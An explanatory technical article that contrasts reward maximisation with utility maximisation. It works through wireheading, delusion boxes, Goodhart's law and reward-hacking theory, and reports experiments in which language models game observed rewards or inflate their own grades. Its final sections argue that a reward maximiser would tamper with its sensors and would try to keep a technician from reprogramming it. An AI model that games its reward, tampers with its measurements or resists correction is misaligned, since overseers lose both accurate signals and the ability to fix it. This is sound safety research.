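# Maximising Reward and Maximising Utility over the World: How They Differ and How to Specify the Second for a Learning Agent

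## What separates maximising reward from maximising utility?

Reward maximisation and utility maximisation are two ways of stating what an artificial agent should achieve. A reward maximiser picks the actions it predicts will bring the highest numbers to its own inputs. A utility maximiser picks the actions it predicts will lead to the best outcomes, as measured by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. Reward maximisation is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Utility maximisation comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. Engineers often treat the two as the same because they try to set up the feedback so that a program can get a high score only by doing its job. The difference becomes apparent when the program can get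 a high score without doing the job.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot to illustrate how AI systems go wrong by accident, and the same robot can illustrate the terms used here. The *agent* is the part that decides, which in this case is the robot's program and not the whole machine. Everything else is the *environment*, including the room, the people in it, the robot's wheels and camera, and the computer that calculates its score. The *world state* is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including the condition of the sensors and things no sensor registers, such as crumbs behind a cabinet. At each step the agent takes an *action* and receives an *observation*. Part of that observation is the *reward*, a single number; the rest might be a camera image. The *history* is the sequence of actions and observations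 so far.

A *policy* is a rule that turns each history into an action, or into probabilities for several actions. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* notes that an agent has only its current inputs and what it has remembered, which for a real machine is less than the full history. To account for uncertainty, we use the *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 30% chance of scoring 10 and a 70% chance of scoring nothing has an expected value of 3.

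By convention, the machinery that computes the reward lies outside the agent because it sets the agent's task. The machinery is still part of the environment, so the agent's actions may be able to change it.

The purest reward maximiser on paper is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines in one line. At step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps, AIXI takes the action

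$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $o$ the rest of the observation. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment: a universal computer $U$ runs it on the agent's actions, and out come observations and rewards. AIXI takes in every such program that fits the history so far and drops a program as soon as its output contradicts what has arrived. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple environments count for most. The alternating maxima and sums are a plan for the rest of AIXI's life, with the best action at every later step for whatever may have arrived by then. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the result in words: AIXI maximises expected cumulative reward, averaged over all computable environments.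 No computer can carry out the calculation exactly, though a scaled-down approximation learned Pacman and a simple form of poker without the rules. The quantity AIXI raises stands in the square brackets, and it is a sum of rewards. One of the programs $q$ may well contain a detailed simulation of an office and its dirt, but the dirt counts only through the rewards that the program puts out.

### The two objectives side by side

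Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, strip the comparison down to an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. They write $B(s\mid a)$ for the probability, by the agent's own lights, that action $a$ leads to world state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ for the probability that reward $r$ arrives in that state. The reward agent takes the action with the highest value of

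$$V^{\mathrm{RL}}(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}r\,B(r\mid s)$$

and the utility agent, whose utility function is $u$, takes the action with the highest value of

$$V_u(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,u(s).$$

Both agents predict which states an action may lead to. The reward agent also predicts the reward it will receive as input in each state, and averages these rewards. The utility agent applies $u$ to the states directly. The formula for $V_u$ does not contain $r$, so an action that changes the reward but nothing that $u$ values cannot raise $V_u$.

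Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with chess. A moderately capable program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss will try to win, but a sufficiently capable one can make its sensors report 1 whatever happens on the board. A program with a utility function over board positions gains nothing from manipulating its sensors.

*Utility versus Reward function*, an essay on how far the two objectives are interchangeable, distinguishes reward and utility functions by their inputs. A reward function takes a history, and the agent receives the result. A utility function takes a world, and no one receives the result; the agent's actions make some worlds more probable and others less. The essay also points out that the utility agent, like the reward agent, gets all its information from its observations, apart from the assumptions it starts with.

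### A robot that can cover its own camera

Suppose a program reads the cleaning robot's camera and gives a reward of 1 if the image shows a clean room and 0 if it does not. The designers' utility function is 1 if the room is clean and 0 if it is dirty, whatever the camera shows. The robot has time for one action.

If the agent cleans, it succeeds with probability 0.8, and the program scores the result accurately. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the expected utility is also 0.8.

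The agent can instead cover the lens with a photograph of a clean room. The program accepts the photograph with probability 0.95, so the expected reward is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The expected utility is 0, because the room is certain to stay dirty.

| Action | Resulting state | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | Clean with probability 0.8, dirty with probability 0.2; lens open | 0.8 | 0.8 |
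| Cover the lens | Dirty; photograph over the lens | 0.95 | 0 |

The reward agent covers the lens and the utility agent cleans, even though they have the same beliefs. Both predict that covering the lens would give the photograph a 95% chance of passing and leave the room dirty. So the reward agent is not mistaken about the facts, and a more accurate model of the office would not change its choice.

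The reward agent cleans whenever cleaning is more likely to succeed than the photograph is to pass, so a better mop or a program that is harder to fool can get it to clean again. This is roughly why ordinary reinforcement learning works. For most systems on most tasks, doing the job has been the easiest way to get reward, and the method works only as long as that remains true. The photograph's chance of passing doesn't affect the utility agent's choice, even if that chance is 100%.

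The gap between the two objectives has a simple form. Write $\rho(s)$ for the reward the agent expects in state $s$, which is the sum over $r$ of $B(r\mid s)\,r$. Then

$$V^{\mathrm{RL}}(a)-V_u(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\,[\rho(s)-u(s)].$$

The difference is 0 for cleaning and 0.95 for covering the lens. A difference that is the same for every action does no harm. For example, a scoring program that added 0.1 to every score would not change either agent's choices. The difference causes harm only if it varies between actions by enough to reverse their order.

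It also follows that a reward agent is formally a utility agent whose utility function is $\rho$. (The essay on utility and reward shows that a utility agent can often be rewritten as a reward agent too.) The goals of the two agents in the example therefore have the same mathematical form but concern different parts of the world, the room for the utility agent and the number at the input for the reward agent.

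A utility agent also has only its beliefs to go by, but it can't raise its expected utility merely by deceiving itself. It judges each action beforehand, using its current beliefs, so it expects the photograph to lead to a dirty room. What it would come to believe after covering the lens does not affect that judgement. In the discussion below *Utility versus Reward function*, a reader suggested that an agent might improve its standing by erasing its memory. The reply was that this tempts only an agent that maximises its *belief about* expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility can still make mistakes, however.

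The agent's choice is only as good as $B(s\mid a)$. If its model cannot distinguish a clean room from a picture of one, the agent will cover the lens by mistake.

A disadvantage of a utility agent, as Everitt and Hutter point out, is that somebody has to write down $u$. This is hard when the goal is as vague as making people happy. It is harder still when $u$ takes the agent's internal representation of a state as its input and the designers cannot read that representation, as with a neural network. Designers of a reward agent avoid both problems, because they only need to give it rewards according to how satisfied they are.

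### The human version of the choice

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, posed a similar choice for people. Neuropsychologists offer to stimulate your brain so that you believe you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. Nozick held that we would not plug in for life, because we want to write the novel and not just feel that we are writing it, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not construct. Everitt and Hutter draw the parallel to agents, arguing that a reward agent would enter the machine and a utility agent would not.

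Most people side with the utility agent when they hear the story. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, about 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter the machine or leaned that way, while 13% said they would. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports two studies in which 84% and 71% of participants declined. It is less clear how much these answers reveal about what people value. In the first of those two studies, by the philosopher Dan Weijers, about a third of those who declined did not accept the story's premises, for instance because they worried that the machine would break down. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that when Weijers rewrote the case to remove such distortions and asked what a man called Boris should do, 54.5% of 82 people chose the machine life for him.

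That dispute is about what is good for a person, and the robot example does not depend on it. The designers want a clean room, and covering the robot's lens does not clean the room.

### A poor measure, or interference with a good one

Reward and utility can diverge in two ways. One is that the reward was a poor measure of utility from the start. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a household robot that can clean three rooms. The proxy, the measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, is 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for the bedroom or the kitchen. The true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two rooms together. If the robot must choose between the attic and the other two rooms, it will choose the attic and earn the lower true reward, even though every sensor works and it has tampered with nothing. Amodei and colleagues give a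 case in which the fault is harder to spot in advance. A robot's use of bleach may ordinarily track how much it cleans, but once the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it pours bleach down the drain.

Alternatively, the agent may corrupt a good measure. Placing the photograph over the lens is one example, and using a *delusion box*, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, is another. Amodei and colleagues point out that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent that can affect enough of its surroundings can interfere with it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward tampering and distinguish two targets. An agent can alter the function that computes the reward, as the robot would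 by rewriting the scoring program, or the information that goes into the function, as the photograph does.

The two ways are not always clearly distinct. One could say that "the image looks clean" was always a poor measure of a clean room, and that the photograph only revealed this. Everitt and colleagues have a useful test for tampering with the reward function, which extends fairly easily to tampering with its inputs. Designers expect the reward to match their intentions as long as certain conditions hold, and an agent tampers when its own action makes one of those conditions fail. The designers assumed the lens would be uncovered, so covering it is tampering. The attic robot did not tamper, because its reward was wrong even though all the assumed conditions held.

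The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Africa and Ting (2025) argue in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that a poor measure requires a more careful specification of the task, whereas interference requires a design in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. For example, a better definition of "clean" would not stop an agent from covering its camera lens.

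An experiment can record both numbers. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran language models through small grid worlds that keep an observed reward and a separate, hidden measure of performance. In one, the agent should water tomatoes, but one square makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 in hidden performance, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 in both. Exploiting that square would produce a gap like GPT-5-mini's. The gap is weak evidence about the model's aims, though, because the prompts mentioned neither the task nor the reward, and the model could have moved onto the square for other reasons.

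Africa and Ting come closer to isolating the effect of the reward. They trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition the grade was the reward; in another the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside score. On summarising news articles, self-grades exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it was not. More than half of the inflation was thus ordinary overconfidence, and the remaining 0.37 or so appeared only when the models controlled their own reward.

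## When does maximising a proxy stop serving the true quantity?

An agent can leave its sensors and scoring program alone and still do badly, because the proxy it maximises is not quite the right quantity. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people try to use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

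A designer cannot learn from either wording how much optimisation pressure is too much, or whether the true quantity will level off or fall. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. *Regressional* Goodhart comes from an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets players who are better than average but worse than the best available. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection goes outside the range in which the correlation held; someone 2.6 metres tall may barely be able to run. In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), answers are long because they are informative, so selecting for length yields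 longer answers that are no better. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone, possibly the agent, deliberately manipulates the proxy.

### Picking the best of n options

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose half of all options are good, with a true utility of 1, and half are bad, with a true utility of 0. An option's proxy score is its true utility plus a random error that is independent of that utility. The agent draws n options and takes the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection. The chosen option's expected true utility is its chance of being good. A larger n means harder optimisation of the proxy.

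The table compares three kinds of error. The Gaussian error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace error, with a scale of 1, has thicker tails, and errors become about 2.7 times rarer with each extra unit of size. The Pareto error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1, so one error in a hundred is larger than 10.

| Options drawn (n) | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Pareto error |
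|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

With two options the Pareto proxy is the best of the three, and with four it is about as good as the Gaussian one, but with 1,000 it is hardly better than picking at random. A designer who tested it with only a few options would see no reason to avoid it.

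This happens because the error distribution determines how strongly a high score indicates a good option. A winner with score s is either a good option with an error of s − 1 or a bad option with an error of s. If p is the probability density of the error, the odds that the winner is good are p(s − 1)/p(s). For the Gaussian error these odds are $e^{s-1/2}$, or about 33 to 1 at a score of 4, and they keep growing. For the Laplace error they are about 2.7 to 1 at every score above 1. For the Pareto error they are $(s/(s-1))^3$, which is 8 to 1 at a score of 2, but 1.4 to 1 at a score of 10 and 1.03 to 1 at a score of 100. When very large errors are common enough, a very high score is evidence of a very large error but hardly any evidence that the option is good.

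Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that the same three outcomes hold for any bounded utility with independent error. What matters is how fast the logarithm of the error's density falls, far out in the tail. If it falls ever faster, the winner's utility approaches the maximum. If it falls at a steady rate, the utility levels off, and if the rate shrinks to zero, the utility returns to the average of an unselected option. They start from an exact formula for the winner's expected utility,

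$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du,$$

where Q(u) is the expected true utility of options at quantile u of the proxy score. At n = 64 about half of the weight falls on the top 1% of scores. A proxy can therefore be accurate on average and still fail under selection.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a condition for the gain to vanish that also covers unbounded utilities. An error X is *heavy-tailed* if $e^{tx}P(X>x)$ goes to infinity with x for every positive t, which means that its tail is thicker than any exponential. Their theorem needs a slightly stronger property: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them alone usually accounts for it. It also requires that the true utility V have a finite mean, that V and X be independent, and that, for some p > 1,

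$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{t^{p}\,P(V>t)}{P(X>t)}=0.$$

Then the expected utility of options whose proxy score exceeds t approaches the plain average of V as t grows. In the opposite case, where P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero and V has no upper limit, the expected utility grows without limit. The outcome therefore depends on how the tails of the error and the utility compare, not on the typical size of the error.

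A common precaution is to penalise an agent for departing from a trusted policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that this need not help when proxy scores have heavy tails. A policy can raise the probability of scores above a large threshold t to about c/t, which adds roughly c to the expected proxy. As t grows, the divergence approaches zero, because extreme scores were not that improbable under the trusted policy. The agent can therefore earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while its behaviour and usefulness stay almost the same.

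### When the error depends on the true utility

Independence between error and utility is a strong assumption, and without it even Gaussian errors can do harm. If the errors in the example instead have a standard deviation of 1 for good options and 2 for bad ones, a score of 6 is about 1,500 times likelier to come from a bad option than from a good one. Selecting hard enough then yields a bad option almost every time, which is worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that when errors are Gaussian and their spread depends on the utility, the selected option's utility tends to whichever level has the noisiest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. They construct a case in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level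 of the goal.

Dependence between the goal and the error can be harmless. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) first study a goal and an error that are jointly Gaussian and correlated, so the error's average shifts with the goal but its spread does not. If the goal varies more than the error, pushing the proxy up still pushes the goal up without limit. In their second case, the goal is never negative, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. Pushing the proxy up then makes the expected goal fall to zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest.

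The evidence so far is fairly reassuring about how often real proxies fail in this way. Gui and colleagues used learned scoring models to pick from n answers to mathematics problems, with n up to 256. The one clear failure in 16 conditions came from a scorer that was given the answers without the questions. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was about 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. On public data covering several kinds of task, failures were rare and all in code generation. However, Gui and colleagues tested only some values of n, and they prove that no finite pool of options can rule out a downturn at a larger n.

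### Proxies that are safe under any amount of optimisation

An agent that acts over time chooses among policies. The standard setting for studying this choice is a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the environment's next state depend only on its present state and the agent's action. The *visit counts* of a policy are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits usually counting for less. A policy's expected total reward J is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the visit count.

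*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* defines two reward functions as *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the functions are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. Suppose a cleaning robot either cleans a room or doesn't, and the true reward is 1 for each of three rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. But a small change to the true reward can make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 per room is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the proxy is higher for cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning only the third.

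Safety is much harder to achieve once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a policy that only cleans the attic, one day in ten, gets an average reward of 0.1, while a policy that always cleans the kitchen gets 0. The true reward is 0.1 for the first policy and 1 for the second. The main theorem shows that such reversals are almost always possible. If the set of policies contains an *open set*, then any two unhackable reward functions rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. The set of all policies that depend only on the current state contains an open set. So does the set of policies whose proxy reward is within a given margin of the best, so ignoring policies with poor proxy scores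 does not help.

The proof relies on J being linear in the visit counts. Each reward function is then a direction in the space of visit counts, and unless two directions coincide, some small step goes up along one and down along the other. That step is always available in an open set but may not be in a finite one, and the paper proves that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for finite sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) states a condition that the original proof had assumed, which is that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. It also extends the impossibility result to errors in a *world model*, an agent's learned account of how its environment works. Over a large set of policies, a wrong model almost inevitably ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, even when the reward function is perfect. A correct utility function therefore doesn't protect an agent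 that has to predict outcomes with an imperfect model.

Hackability means only that a harmful reversal exists somewhere, and an optimiser may never come across it. The definition also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward. Complex policies of this kind matter less, because an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to find them, but simple ones can appear early in training and lead designers to trust a proxy that later lowers the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* acknowledges that its definition is arguably too strict. Still, the results mean that we cannot expect to write a simplified reward that is safe no matter how hard or how freely an agent optimises it.

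### Why the true reward first rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how training on a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. In a finite Markov decision process, the visit counts of all policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners are policies that never act at random. Training moves the policy through this solid in whichever available direction raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, and training starts in the interior, both rise at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

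A simplified cleaning robot shows how maximising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. Its battery holds three units of charge, and cleaning a kitchen takes two units while cleaning a hallway takes one. The designers care only about kitchens, but the proxy counts every room. Starting from nothing, the robot raises its average number of kitchens and hallways equally until it reaches the battery limit at one of each. The proxy is now 2 and the true reward is 1. The robot can still raise the proxy by giving up kitchens, since each one frees enough charge for two hallways. It ends with three hallways and no kitchens, so the proxy is 3 and the true reward is back to 0.

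To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments and random pairs of reward functions, then optimised one function in each pair, the proxy, to varying degrees. The true reward, given by the other function, rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This shows that the effect can occur in examples that weren't designed to produce it, but designers don't choose proxies at random, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common the effect is in real projects.

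The geometry also suggests a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. Training should end when the proxy gained per unit of distance moved through the space of visit counts falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the robot example, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit and the second 0.45, so the robot stops at one kitchen and one hallway. It could have cleaned one and a half kitchens on average, so it loses a third of the attainable true reward by stopping there. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as with no rule.

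### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers seldom know the angle between a proxy and the true reward, but they often know that the proxy has tracked their goal under ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. The trained vehicles raise average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

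Write R for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy, $\pi_0$ for the reference policy and σ for a reward's standard deviation under that policy. For any policy π that visits only states and actions the reference policy also visits,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here J is scaled to an average per step, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the reference policy's. It grows quickly when the new policy spends much of its time where the reference policy rarely went. With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations if χ² is 1. If χ² is 10, the lower bound is −0.42, so the true reward may fall.

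In practice, this means maximising the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². In the traffic simulation, the reference policy had a true reward of −2,280. Optimising the proxy alone lowered this to −57,380, while the best penalised version reached −1,150. The more common penalty, on differences in action probabilities, failed to improve on the reference policy in two of the five environments. Small differences in action probabilities can add up to large differences in the states a policy reaches.

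The bound protects a designer from ending up worse off, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) changes the proxy instead of restraining the agent, and proves that the repaired proxy is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, in its model, a proxy must carry an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward for unrestrained optimisation to be safe. With fewer, a sufficiently capable maximiser causes a catastrophe. But even a proxy with little information can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

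### Mistaking a means for an end

A proxy can correlate highly with the true quantity and still serve it badly when maximised. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example. It considers a reward function that gives some credit to *instrumental* goals, which people want only as a means, as well as to *terminal* goals, which they want for their own sake.

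The environment has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental state −1 and the terminal state a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state at each step. There it can stay, or move on to the terminal state, which sends it back to the common state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy is always to move on. One round takes 102 steps on average and earns a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

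Now suppose the proxy is 95% true reward and 5% *value*, meaning how good the future looks from a given state. Relative to the common state, the instrumental state has a value of about 97, because the large reward is one step away. Its proxy reward is therefore 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97, or about 3.9. An agent that stays there collects 3.9 per step, whereas going round the circuit yields a proxy reward of only about 1.0 per step. So the maximiser stays for ever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. With these numbers, any share of value above about 2% has the same effect.

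Under the best policy, this proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.999. Even so, a policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues shows why. The best policy spends about 1% of its time in the instrumental state, so a policy that never leaves that state has a χ² divergence of 101 from the best policy. The penalty term in the bound is then 0.49, while the proxy gain is 0.29 standard deviations. The bound therefore allows the true reward to fall by 0.20 standard deviations, and it falls by almost exactly that much.

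A mixture of this kind can easily arise when a program learns a reward function from human choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. When people compare two stretches of behaviour, they consider where each leads as well as the rewards along the way, but common methods assume they compare only the rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps with those consequences in mind, and their comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so the proxy consists entirely of value.

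They point to an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting proxy reward for being close to the key. The game has the same two features that make the three-state example fragile. The rewarding state is hard to revisit, and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to occupy. Their theorem on slight mixing covers only the three-state case, and how far it extends to other environments with these features is an open problem.

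## Why would a reward maximiser interfere with its measurement?

The agent on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge exploited a flawed proxy without changing how it was computed. An agent that can alter its own inputs doesn't need such flaws, because it can set its reward directly. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) ask which kinds of agent would do this. They give each agent a delusion box, the hypothetical device for rewriting observations, and work out whether using it would raise the agent's utility.

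The box sits between the agent and an *inner environment*, which contains everything else. The agent's action has two parts, $a=\langle d,a_e\rangle$. The inner environment responds to $a_e$, which might be a turn of a robot's wheels, and sends out an observation $o_e$. The box then runs $d$, a program that the agent supplies, and the agent receives

$$o=d(a,o_e).$$

The delusion box passes observations on unchanged until the agent supplies a different program. A photograph over a camera lens is a crude example, and so is any method of reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward.

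### The reward agent's threshold

Ring and Orseau compare four variants of AIXI that differ only in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to later steps. The reward agent's utility at each step is the reward it receives, a number from 0 to 1.

Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence. Suppose it programs the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. If the box exists, the agent receives 1 per step, and if not, it receives 0 at worst. Its expected reward per step is therefore at least P. Now suppose it leaves the box alone. If the box exists, the agent receives its ordinary average reward, $\bar r$, and if not, it receives 1 at best. Its expected reward is then at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. Using the box is certainly better once

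$$P>P\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.6 per step by ordinary means will use the box once P exceeds 1/1.4, or about 0.71. For an agent that earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91.

The agent may well use the box at a lower P than the calculation requires, since the calculation takes the worst case for the box and the best case for ordinary work. If the agent expects 0.6 from ordinary work whether or not the box exists, any P above 0.6 is enough for it to prefer the box. It might also be able to keep working while it programs the box, because $d$ and $a_e$ are separate parts of the action. It would then give up no reward by trying the box, so any P above zero would be enough.

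*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a small grid world where an agent that reaches a certain tile can replace every later reward with the largest number the program allows. That number is about $10^{16}$, far more than the agent could earn by following the rules. The demonstration illustrates why a reward maximiser would interfere with its measurement, but it is not independent evidence that one would, because its designer put the tile there for that purpose.

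Wireheading means raising the measured reward by interfering with its measurement or delivery. The word comes from a 1954 experiment in which a rat pushed a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to this experiment. His remedy, from *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), is to compute utility from the agent's world model instead of its observations.

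### Agents without a reward signal

Removing the reward signal does not by itself solve the problem. Ring and Orseau's *goal-seeking* agent receives no reward, but its utility function takes observations as inputs, so faking the observations satisfies the goal just as well as doing the task. The agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of getting there. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal takes 3 steps, and the real task takes 10. The agent's expected utility is at least P/8 with the box and at most 1/1,024 without it, so it uses the box once P exceeds 1/128, a much lower threshold than the reward agent's.

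The *prediction-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes mistakes in the real environment, which is complicated, but would make none if a box showed it the same image for ever. It needs to make fewer mistakes to learn that its environment contains some box than to learn exactly which environment it is in. Ring and Orseau argue that as soon as the agent assigns a probability above one half to the box's existence, it will program the box to produce a predictable sequence and shut out the real environment.

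The *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of all environments consistent with its history. Observations the agent writes itself are the same in every environment that contains a box, so it needs observations from the inner environment to distinguish those environments. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent, which knows the true environment when it plans, will not consistently use the box. They expect a learning version to behave similarly.

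*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds two conditions to this conclusion. The knowledge-seeking agent may prefer the environment to the box if it cannot predict the environment and the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. A box with a good source of randomness could keep surprising the agent, which might then prefer the box.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as designed. However, it is designed to acquire knowledge, so although it would have no reason to cover the lens permanently, it would also have none to clean the room.

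### When other things can change the agent's code

So far the agents have risked nothing by using the box, because nothing could damage them. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An outside computer runs whatever code it finds there. Ring and Orseau also define a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

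They then consider a simple case in which the environment can either leave the reward agent's code alone or replace it with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The reward agent only needs to overwrite the reward, so the rest of its observation can still carry accurate information about the world. The optimal reward agent sets its reward to 1 while its code is intact, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton replaces it. The reward is therefore 1 at exactly the steps where the survival agent's utility is 1, so the two agents have the same objective and choose the same actions.

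Suppose the cleaning robot has secured a reward of 1 per step, cares about the next 100 steps, and expects a 2% chance at each step that a technician will reprogram it. Its expected total reward is about 42. Halving the risk to 1% raises the total to about 63. Cleaning the room adds nothing, so the robot puts its remaining effort into keeping the technician away.

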